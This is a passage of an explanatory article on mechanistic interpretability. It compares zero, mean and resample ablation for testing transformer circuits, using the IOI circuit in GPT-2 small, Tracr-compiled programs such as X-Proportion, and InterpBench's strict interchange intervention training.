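# Ground-truth circuit benchmarks for comparing ways of ablating the rest of a model

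## Circuits, ablation and why known answers are needed

A ground-truth circuit benchmark is a collection of small neural networks whose inner workings researchers know because they built them in. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs, relies heavily on experiments in which researchers disable most of a model and see whether the part left running still does the job. The result depends, sometimes a lot, on how they disable the other parts. Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary language model, so researchers can't tell which way of disabling is sound. They use the benchmark to test each way on models where the answer is known.

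### A transformer as a graph

GPT-style language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, which each layer updates. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls each position's vector the residual stream. Every head and MLP reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of earlier layers.

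Because it is a sum, one can split a component's input into the separate contributions of all the components before it. This is what justifies drawing the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each node to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. (A head takes three inputs, the query, key and value, and the count keeps the edges into each apart.)

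A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that, according to whoever proposes it, carries out some task. Everything else in the graph is the circuit's complement. The usual test of a circuit is to run the model on a prompt, let the circuit compute as normal, and overwrite what the complement sends. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, the input to a node *v* becomes

$$\sum_{u \to v} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

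where *i* is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other, *z* is what node *u* outputs in the current run, and *z′* is the replacement. Their example is subject–verb agreement. The prompt "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", and the replacements come from a run on "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still favours "are" by about the same margin with every non-circuit edge carrying the singular version, the circuit passes. Researchers call the degree to which it passes the circuit's faithfulness.

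In the formula, the retained components recompute their activations on inputs that are now partly artificial, rather than reusing their activations from the intact model.

### What to put in the complement's place

Ablation means overwriting a component's activation to remove its contribution. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a chosen set of prompts, and resample ablation with the component's activation on another prompt, called the donor. Adding random noise is another option but matters less here.

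Zero ablation is the simplest method, but hardly anyone defends it on principle. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that an activation of zero has no special meaning to a model, and that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a built-in offset. Zero ablation is still used, though. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary but uses it in its main experiments, then repeats them with means as a check. Mean and resample ablation both stay closer to activations the model normally produces, but they remove only what varies across the prompts and leave whatever is constant.

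A toy model with three components shows how much the choice of ablation method can matter. Components A and B each output a number. Component C adds the two, subtracts 3, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. C's output represents the model's margin in favour of the right answer. On the prompt under test, A outputs 2 and B outputs 4, so C outputs 3. The proposed circuit is A and C, which makes B the complement. On two other prompts, available as donors, B outputs 0 and 6, an average of 3.

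| What replaces B's output | C's output | Share of the full model's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0% |
| Mean (3) | 2 | 67% |
| Resample, first donor (0) | 0 | 0% |
| Resample, second donor (6) | 5 | 167% |
| Resample, averaged over both donors | 2.5 | 83% |

The circuit is the same in every row. It fails under zero ablation because C's subtraction of 3 roughly cancels B's usual output, and zero ablation removes that output but not the subtraction. Mean ablation and averaged resampling give different results because C has a cut-off at zero. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while averaged resampling averages the effects of many insertions, and that the two can differ in a non-linear model.

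Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can hurt a model. Deletion removes information the model needed. The new value can also carry false information, which they call spoofing, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were a different prompt or an incoherent input unlike any in training. A faithfulness score mixes the two effects in proportions that depend on the replacement. They ranked the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small by how much ablating each one hurt performance on a single task, and compared the rankings from different ablation methods with one obtained by resampling from a carefully matched partner prompt. The rank correlation was about 0.83 for mean ablation and for ordinary resampling, but only 0.59 for zero ablation.

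### The circuit for indirect objects

That task is indirect object identification (IOI), and the circuit for it is the most studied in the field. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

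Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they mean-ablated everything else, taking the averages over the ABC distribution, which uses the same sentence templates filled with three unrelated names. Averages over the IOI prompts would have removed too little, because every IOI prompt repeats a name and the averages would have preserved that information.

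The score is the share of the logit difference that survives:

$$100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[F(x)_{\text{correct}} - F(x)_{\text{incorrect}}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[M(x)_{\text{correct}} - M(x)_{\text{incorrect}}\right]}$$

Here *M* is the full model, *F* is the model with the complement ablated, and the averages run over prompts. A circuit with the full model's average preference scores 100%. A negative score means the circuit prefers the wrong name, and a score over 100% means it prefers the right one more strongly than the full model does. The full model's average preference was 3.56, and the IOI circuit fell short of it by 0.46, which gives the published 87%.

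### Six choices behind one percentage

The 87% may depend partly on the procedure as well as on the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) breaks the procedure into six choices and lists the settings of seven published studies, no two of which agree on all six. The table gives the options for each choice, with the settings used by Wang and colleagues and those used in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). The latter paper introduced ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by trying to remove one edge after another.

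| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or branches (whole paths from input to output) | Nodes | Edges |
| Value | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All, or only specified ones | Specified | All |
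| Direction | Corrupt a normal run, or restore normal activations in a corrupted run | Corrupt | Corrupt |
| Set | The circuit, or its complement | Complement | Complement |

The direction of patching and the set of activations patched both change the experiment. Restoring the circuit's normal activations in a corrupted run differs from corrupting the circuit's complement in a normal run, even though both have the full model's behaviour as their target. In the restoring version, signal from the normal prompt can leak out through edges that are not part of the circuit.

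Miller and colleagues then re-scored the IOI circuit, changing a few settings at a time. The most surprising result came from changing the type of component ablated. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as heads joined by particular edges, yet they ablated heads, which leaves every edge between two retained heads intact whether or not it belongs to the circuit. Ablating the edges outside the circuit best matches the published hypothesis, but in a companion post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller and colleagues report that this brings the average score close to 150%, meaning the circuit overshoots the model by about half. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores. Resampling from ABC prompts also lowered them, though the difference was statistically significant only for node ablation. (Hanna and colleagues had guessed that means and resampling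 would give similar results.) Across the combinations of settings, some scores were above 100% and some were below 0%.

Smaller details also affected the score. Prompts with the names in one order scored consistently higher than prompts with the other. Scores rose with the number of ABC prompts used to compute the mean, and according to the post it takes only about four to reproduce 87%. The published formula divides one average by another, and taking the percentage on each prompt before averaging gives substantially higher figures. Scores on single prompts vary widely, and some exceed 10,000%. Part of this variation must come from the division, since the denominator is near zero when the full model barely separates the two names. The division probably does not explain all of it, because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, measured the distance between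 whole output distributions, which involves no such division, and still found ordinary IOI prompts on which the circuit behaves unlike the model.

Some of the six choices have a defensible answer. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges with edge ablation, and testing a circuit specified at certain token positions at those positions. They don't recommend a particular replacement value. A commenter on their post suggested that a mean and a single donor are both ways to approximate the average of the model's output over all donors with less compute. A co-author replied that a single donor also pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer. The team saw this clearly in a circuit from the larger model Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resampling, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%, well below guessing, because every donor prompt named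 a player of a different sport.

They think the ablation value helps define the task. Zero ablation requires the IOI circuit to include whatever decides that a name should come next. Mean ablation over ABC prompts already supplies that, so it tests only the choice between names. This seems right, but it doesn't give a researcher who already knows what she wants to measure a way to check that her score measures it.

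### Why a hand-found circuit cannot settle it

Checking which score ranks a widely trusted circuit highest is not a neutral test of ablation methods if the circuit was itself found by ablation. Researchers found the IOI circuit by ablating parts of the model and measuring the logit difference, so using it to judge ablation methods partly measures how closely each one resembles the method that found it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied several circuit-finding choices at once in GPT-2 small and got many different IOI circuits.

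There is also direct evidence that the circuit is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that produced a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also tried a cruder circuit that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Judged by faithfulness alone, the cruder circuit was better, because it missed the full model's logit difference by about 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they endorsed.

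Conmy and colleagues judged search algorithms against hand-found circuits, including an IOI circuit with 1,041 edges, but they expect these references to contain some edges that do not belong and to lack others that do. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, still find that the replacement value changes which of two equally large IOI circuits scores higher.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that validating a test protocol requires checking that it distinguishes true circuits from false ones, but the true circuits are unknown for the models people care about. Researchers therefore build models whose circuits are known. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights. InterpBench trains more natural-looking transformers to implement a chosen circuit, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of 2025 includes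 one such model alongside ordinary language models.

### Scoring edges against a known circuit

When the correct circuit is known, finding it can be treated as a classification problem, as Conmy and colleagues do, in which each edge in the graph either belongs to the circuit or doesn't. A search method scores every edge and includes those above some threshold in its proposed circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of the known circuit's edges that the method includes, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it includes.

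The toy model from earlier has five edges. Suppose the known circuit runs from the input through A and C to the output, and a search method scores the edges like this:

| Edge | Score | In the known circuit? | True-positive rate if the cut falls here | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → output | 0.9 | Yes | 1/3 | 0 |
| A → C | 0.8 | Yes | 2/3 | 0 |
| B → C | 0.5 | No | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| input → A | 0.4 | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
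| input → B | 0.1 | No | 1 | 1 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it, the AUROC, summarises the ranking in one number. Here the curve has height 2/3 over the first half of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the second, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen true edge outscores a randomly chosen false one. Of the six possible pairs here, only input → A and B → C are ranked in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random scores average 0.5.

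In a large graph most edges are false, so even a low false-positive rate can mean many wrong edges. With 1,041 true edges out of about 32,000, a rate of 3% includes over 900 false ones. AUROC also depends on which edges are labelled true, and that can be debatable. C subtracts 3 because B usually supplies about 3, so one could argue that B → C belongs in the circuit. If that edge is labelled true, the same scores give an AUROC of 1.

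## Compiled models: the correct circuit depends on the ablation

One way to get a transformer with a known circuit is to write an algorithm and then work out weights that implement it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that produces the weights automatically, without training.

### From a program to weights

The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language that *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced to describe what a transformer can compute. A RASP program works on whole sequences. The built-in sequence `tokens` is the input, and the built-in sequence `indices` numbers the positions from 0. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, roughly as an MLP does. For a five-letter word, multiplying `indices` by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. Together, `select` and `aggregate` move information between positions,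 roughly as an attention head does. `select` compares two sequences and marks, for each position, the positions to draw on. `aggregate` then averages a sequence over the marked positions.

Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x. Later papers call it X-Proportion. The table shows the whole program, with its values on the input x, a, c, x. Layer numbers start from 0, and Attn 1.0 is the only head in layer 1.

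| Line of the program | Where the model computes it | Value on x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | MLP 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Attention pattern of Attn 1.0 | Each position marks itself and all earlier ones |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | Output of Attn 1.0 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph with a node for each operation.
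2. It works out every value that each node could output. This is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are both finite.
3. It turns each node into a piece of a transformer. Elementwise operations become MLPs, which act as lookup tables for categories and as piecewise linear approximations for numbers. A `select` and `aggregate` pair becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers so that nothing runs before the results it depends on.
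5. It gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, which no other variable uses at any layer.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

The compiled model for X-Proportion has two layers, each with one head and one MLP, and a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of these hold the input embedding, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The head in layer 0 and the MLP in layer 1 do nothing and are there only because a transformer alternates between attention and MLPs.

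An attention head can't simply pick positions. It computes a score for each position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Tracr makes the scores so large that the weights come out almost exactly as the program requires. When Attn 1.0 computes its output at position *i*, the score for position *j* is

$$100\left(s_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, m_j\right)$$

where *s* is 1 if `prevs` marks *j* for *i* and 0 otherwise, and *m* is 1 only for a start marker that Tracr requires at the front of every input. Marked positions score 100, the start marker scores 50 and the rest score 0. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a gap of 50 is effectively infinite. The head therefore averages over the marked positions, and the start marker gets weight only if the program marks nothing.

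Every dimension of a compiled model's residual stream has a label, so we can look up which component writes each variable and which components read it. In X-Proportion, four edges carry information the program uses: input to MLP 0, MLP 0 to Attn 1.0, input to Attn 1.0, and Attn 1.0 to the output.

This knowledge covers only the weights the compiler produces. Lindner and colleagues also trained a projection to compress the residual stream of a compiled sorting model. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. It seems to have stored each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled model has a separate dimension for each possible position.

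Writing RASP is slow, which limits how many compiled models people make. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 programs and their compiled transformers. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. Most use 3 to 10 RASP functions, the longest uses 43, and the largest model has 2.7 million parameters. Because some programs don't convert to equivalent weights, Thurnherr and Scheurer ran both the program and the compiled weights on 1,000 test inputs. They recommend the set for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because compiled weights are so unlike trained ones. Lindner and colleagues likewise call such tests a minimum bar. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to train more natural-looking transformers on 30 compiled programs. Only 8 were usable, because 21 of the trained models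 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs and one program took too long to compile.

### Ablating one edge of X-Proportion

The disputed edge runs from the input to Attn 1.0. Miller and colleagues point out that the head uses this edge only for positional information. (Strictly, it also uses the start marker and a constant that feeds into the marker's score, but both are the same in every input.) Information about the letters reaches the head only through MLP 0, as `is_x`.

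Suppose the prompt is x, a, c, x and the donor is a, x, x, c. Resampling the edge changes the letters the head receives from the input, but the head doesn't use them. The position numbers stay the same, because the second token is second in every input, so the attention pattern and the output don't change. Zeroing the edge removes the position numbers too. Every score becomes 0, and the head spreads its weight equally over five positions, the four tokens and the start marker. Two of the five hold an x, so the output is 2/5 everywhere. Miller and colleagues conclude that the edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

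They don't work through mean ablation for this model, but the answer follows from the way Tracr builds the head. What comes next is a derivation, not a published result. A mean taken separately at each position turns the letters into frequencies and leaves the position numbers alone, since averaging identical vectors changes nothing. The output stays correct and the edge is unnecessary. A mean pooled over all positions gives every position the same blurred position vector. The head can no longer tell positions apart, all its scores are equal, and it outputs 2/5 everywhere, exactly as it does with zeros. The edge is then necessary. (If the pooling leaves the start marker alone, the head averages over the four tokens and outputs 1/2 everywhere, which happens to be right at two positions out of four.)

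The next table adds the edge from MLP 0 to Attn 1.0 for contrast. Its entries are also derived, and the means are calculated assuming that x, a, b and c are equally common at every position.

| What replaces the edge's signal | Output when ablating input → Attn 1.0 | Output when ablating MLP 0 → Attn 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal run) | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Donor a, x, x, c | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |
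| Mean at each position | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/4 everywhere |
| Mean pooled over positions | 2/5 everywhere | 1/5 everywhere |
| Zero | 2/5 everywhere | 0 everywhere |

Every replacement damages the output when applied to the edge from MLP 0, though by different amounts. So on this prompt, the edge from the input is the only one whose necessity depends on the replacement. Everything the head uses from that edge is the same in every input. The table also shows that "mean ablation" doesn't fully specify a procedure. In their IOI circuit work, Wang and colleagues averaged separately at each token position, so their method would treat the positional edge here as resampling does.

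A test that ablates whole components would miss the disagreement, because the input, MLP 0 and Attn 1.0 belong to the circuit under any of these replacements, and keeping all three keeps every edge between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies evaluate circuits by ablating whole components.

Researchers often use a second Tracr model, Reverse, which outputs a list backwards. It uses the current position and the length of the list to find which position to copy from. If the donors are as long as the prompt, these values are the same in both, so by the same reasoning resampling should keep only the edges that carry the list's items. The circuit would then leave out the computation that finds the right position, which is most of the program.

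### Two versions of the correct circuit

Conmy and colleagues used X-Proportion and Reverse to test ACDC and two other search methods: Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over components, and HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning), which ranks components by their gradients. Their correct circuits have 10 edges for X-Proportion and 15 for Reverse, because they split each head into several nodes. These include the edges that carry only positions. But their main experiments searched by resampling, and recovery looked poor. An appendix repeats the experiments with zeros. The AUROCs for edges were:

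| Search method | X-Proportion, resampling | Reverse, resampling | X-Proportion, zeros | Reverse, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.525 | 0.193 | 0.829 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.679 | 0.577 |

Conmy and colleagues had already reported that ACDC recovers both circuits perfectly when the search uses zero ablation. Miller and colleagues instead kept resampling in the search and changed the correct circuit to match, removing the edges that resampling makes unnecessary. All three methods then scored perfectly on both models.

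At the same time, they changed Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score edges directly. Conmy and colleagues had scored nodes and then included every edge between two selected nodes. That can make a correct ranking impossible, since two important nodes may have an unimportant edge between them. Subnetwork Probing scored 1.000 on both models when Conmy and colleagues judged it on nodes alone, so including these edges probably explains why it fell short even with zero ablation.

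The perfect scores aren't much evidence about which ablation is better. ACDC removes edges that make little difference when resampled, and the revised correct circuit consists of the edges that do make a difference, so ACDC could hardly fail in a model this small. The result is more informative about Subnetwork Probing and HISP, which rely on learned masks and gradients and could have failed even with the right target.

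The mismatch may also not fully explain the low scores under resampling. Conmy and colleagues knew that resampling would hide components that depend only on position, and their appendix on the Tracr tasks describes randomising the positional embeddings in the donors to fix this. In the example above, a donor whose four positions carried the numbers 2, 0, 3 and 1 would change the output to 2/3, 0, 1/2, 1/2. The edge from the input would then matter under resampling too, and the search should have found it. Miller and colleagues leave this step out of their explanation.

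The scores look more like those of a search that missed the positional edges anyway. Conmy and colleagues draw their ROC curves pessimistically, giving no credit between the points a method reaches, so a method that never finds certain edges can score well below 0.5. ACDC would get exactly 0.200 on Reverse if it found 3 of the 15 edges and no false ones. That would fit the reasoning about Reverse above, but the published numbers don't establish that this happened.

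Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, report another perfect recovery on the same two models. Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. They resample the removed edges in language models, but set them to zero in the Tracr models, following Conmy and colleagues. They probably had to, because the correct circuit they compared against includes positional edges, which have no effect on the output under ordinary resampling. A method that favours small circuits would drop those edges, and the comparison would count this as an error.

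Bhaskar and colleagues also had to adjust their training settings for Reverse, where it was easy to prune too much or too little. Because the correct circuit was known, they could check the result edge by edge instead of relying on indirect signs such as faithfulness, as they would have had to with an ordinary language model. These studies all use the same two programs, so their agreement is weaker support than three separate tests would be.

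Trained models show some sign of the same effect, but in the opposite direction. When Conmy and colleagues switched from resampling to zeros, ACDC's AUROC against the hand-found IOI circuit fell from 0.869 to 0.539. It fell from 0.853 to 0.701 on completing years, and from 0.982 to 0.906 on completing Python documentation. Researchers had originally tested those circuits with means or resampling, so the drops may come from searching with a different ablation. But zeros may also do more damage to trained models, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

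### What knowing the program settles

Miller and colleagues conclude that the correct circuit depends on the ablation and the metric as well as the prompts. X-Proportion is good evidence for this because every weight in the model has a known purpose. Two different sets of edges both reproduce its output exactly on the same prompts, and they differ only because the other edges are ablated differently. Two IOI circuits might instead differ because nobody fully understands how GPT-2 small does the task.

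The ambiguity lies largely in the question, and stating the question clearly mostly settles which ablation is right. Zeros suit someone who wants to know what the model needs in order to compute the proportion from scratch, while resampling suits someone who wants to know how the output depends on the letters. Miller and colleagues take a similar line when they ask whether working out positions is part of the task. But the prompts alone aren't enough to determine the ablation, and the question has to be very exact. "How does the output depend on the input?" doesn't settle whether donors keep their positions in order, or whether an average runs over one position or all of them, and in X-Proportion both choices change the answer. A question precise enough to specify which information the ablation should destroy already contains most of the ablation policy.

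Zero ablation can also give the wrong answer to the from-scratch question. On a prompt with no x, such as a, b, c, a, `is_x` is 0 at every position, so zeroing the edge from MLP 0 to Attn 1.0 changes nothing. The test would class the edge as unnecessary even though the program uses it on every input. Resampling from a, x, x, c does reveal the edge, because the output becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 instead of 0 throughout. (This too follows from the construction.) So zero ablation recovers the program's edges only on prompts where the variables it removes aren't already zero.

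A different objection is that the program stays the same whatever anyone ablates. Its second line compares position numbers, and the head gets those numbers through the edge from the input, so the edge is part of the mechanism. On this view, resampling is insensitive to some real edges. This is a strong objection, because an explanation based only on the resampling circuit would leave out why the head averages over earlier tokens and not later ones, and nobody could rebuild the model without knowing that.

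Drawing a circuit by tracing which components read which variables also involves choices. Tracr adds the start marker and the constant to make attention work. Neither is in the program, so researchers have to decide whether to count them as part of the algorithm. Tracing is also easy only because Tracr labels every variable. In a trained model, researchers usually have to infer what a component uses by ablating its inputs, so they again have to choose what to replace those inputs with.

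Anyone using compiled models as a benchmark therefore has two reasonable options. They can derive the correct circuit under the same ablation that the search method uses, or they can score against everything the program reads and expect resampling methods to miss edges that carry constants. Mixing the two without noticing counts differences caused by the ablation as errors in the search method.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several complementary checks instead of one number, because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. On X-Proportion, running more than one ablation would also provide information that a single ablation can't. An edge that matters under zero ablation but not under resampling probably carries something the model uses that doesn't vary between the prompt and the donor.

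## Training a chosen circuit into a transformer

Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, so a method that works well there may fail on an ordinary transformer. For InterpBench, they instead train a transformer by gradient descent. Throughout training, they swap activations inside it and penalise any part that has the wrong effect on the output.

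### Interchange intervention training

Their method extends interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). Geiger and colleagues designed IIT to build existing knowledge about a task into a network so that the network would generalise better and be easier to interpret, not to create a benchmark.

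IIT starts from a high-level model, a small program or graph whose variables have known meanings. The low-level model is the network to train. An alignment assigns each high-level variable to a part of the network. If that part plays the variable's role, then setting both to the values they take on another input should change both models' outputs in the same way.

Giving a part its value from another input is resample ablation, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. Let IntInv(*M*, *b*, *s*, *V*) be the output of model *M* on a base input *b* when *V* takes the value it has on a donor input *s*. The IIT loss for one high-level variable *V* is

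$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(H, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(L, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

where *H* is the high-level model, *L* is the network and Π(*V*) is the part of the network aligned with *V*. "Loss" is any standard training loss, such as cross-entropy. *H* stays fixed, and gradient descent adjusts *L* until the two agree.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which a network has to compute "and". The high-level model stores the first input in V₁ and the second in V₂, and outputs true if both are true. The network has two hidden units, aligned with V₁ and V₂. With true as 1 and false as 0, they compute

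$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

and the network outputs true if the two add up to more than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. Now take (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the donor, and swap V₁. In the high-level model V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the output is true. In the network, *h*₁ becomes 0.45 and *h*₂ stays at 0.5. They add up to 0.95, so the output is false. No ordinary input puts the network in this state, which is why testing it on inputs alone would never reveal the disagreement.

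Swapping each of two variables across 16 ordered pairs of base and donor gives 32 tests. The network's output differs from the high-level model's on 6 of them. Geiger and colleagues call the share of matching outputs the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is 81.25% here. One training update on a single mismatched pair raised it to 100% and left the network's normal answers unchanged.

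### What IIT leaves free

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching swaps in the two models always have matching effects. But IIT only swaps parts of the network that the alignment covers, so the rest can do anything as long as the ordinary outputs and the results of the aligned swaps are correct.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a high-level model that computes 3*x* + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which is in the circuit. The following numbers are invented to fit their description. Node A, the aligned node, computes 3*x*. Node B computes *x* + 2, node C computes −*x*, and the network outputs their sum. The base input is 1 and the donor input is 4.

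| Swapped from the donor | A | B | C | Network's output | Output if the circuit were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 12 | 3 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 6 | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| B and C | 3 | 6 | −4 | 5 | 5 |

This network is accurate on every input, and swapping A always has the right effect, so its IIT loss is zero. But B and C both affect the output, although neither is supposed to be in the circuit. A also doesn't compute everything it is supposed to, because the 2 comes from B. Gupta and colleagues mention both problems.

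The last row of the table shows that B's and C's errors cancel when both take their values from the same donor. A faithfulness test that resampled the whole complement from one donor would therefore give this circuit a perfect score, and only swapping B and C separately reveals the leak.

Gupta and colleagues reconcile this with the proof on the project's web page, explaining that the proof is valid for the interventions Geiger and colleagues consider, which leave out the unaligned parts. The formal notion of abstraction they appeal to also covers interventions on those parts, so a zero loss establishes something weaker than abstraction in that sense.

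### Strict interchange intervention training

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a penalty for unaligned nodes that affect the output. For most InterpBench models, the high-level model *H* is a transformer compiled by Tracr, and the nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Gupta and colleagues align each compiled MLP with the MLP in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled head with a randomly chosen head in the same layer. A compiled layer usually has one or two heads and the new transformer has up to four, so some heads are left over and should not affect the output.

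SIIT uses three losses, each with its own weight *w*:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} &= w_{\text{IIT}}\ \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(H, b, s, V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} &= w_{\text{strict}}\ \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(L, b, s, V^L)\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} &= w_{\text{behaviour}}\ \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ L(b)\big)
\end{aligned}
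$$

Here *V*ᴴ is a node of the compiled model, *V*ᴸ is an unaligned node of the new transformer, and *y*_b is the correct output for the base input. The strictness loss is low when the transformer still gives the right answer for *b* after an unaligned node takes its value from *s*. The behaviour loss is ordinary training with no swaps. In the original algorithm, each pass through the training loop works like this:

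1. Draw a batch of base inputs and a batch of donors.
2. Pick one node of the compiled model at random. Swap it and its aligned counterpart, compute the IIT loss and update the transformer's weights.
3. Pick one unaligned node at random. Swap it, compute the strictness loss and update the weights again.
4. Run the transformer on the base inputs without any swap, compute the behaviour loss and update the weights a third time.

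Two accuracy measures determine when training can stop. IIA is the share of cases in which the transformer and the compiled model give the same output after the same aligned swap. Strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA) is the share of cases in which swapping an unaligned node leaves the transformer's output unchanged. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until both reached 100% on validation data.

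The losses can conflict. In a sweep over four tasks, the best results usually came from setting the strictness weight to half the other two weights. Lower values reduced SIIA, and higher values reduced IIA. The best setting also depends on the task. The main models use strictness weights from 0.4 to 10, with 10 used for the X-Proportion program from the previous section.

Gupta and colleagues also tried more direct ways of keeping unaligned nodes out of the computation, such as freezing their weights or stopping gradients from flowing through them. None worked as well as the strictness loss, and they suspect the small residual stream is the reason. Unaligned nodes start with random weights, so they add noise to the few dimensions the circuit needs. Freezing those weights would preserve the noise, whereas the strictness loss reduces it.

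### A circuit defined by resampling

Anyone can read a Tracr model's circuit off its labelled weights, but the evidence for an SIIT model's circuit is that the transformer responded correctly to a large sample of swaps, all of which were resample ablations.

The strictness loss affects what "known circuit" means, because it penalises an unaligned node only for effects that differ between the base and the donor. An unaligned head that writes the same vector on every input incurs no penalty, even if later components depend on that vector. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an unaligned node that is constant on the training inputs may vary on others.

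The IIT loss similarly fails to constrain constant outputs. If a compiled head's output is the same for every input, swapping it has no effect in the compiled model, so the loss only requires that swapping its counterpart in the trained model also has no effect. The counterpart could write a different constant or none at all. SIIT therefore fixes the parts of a mechanism that resampling can detect and leaves the constant parts open. The dispute over positional edges in X-Proportion was also about this kind of constant, but it concerned how to interpret a mechanism that was fully specified.

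### Swapping several nodes at once

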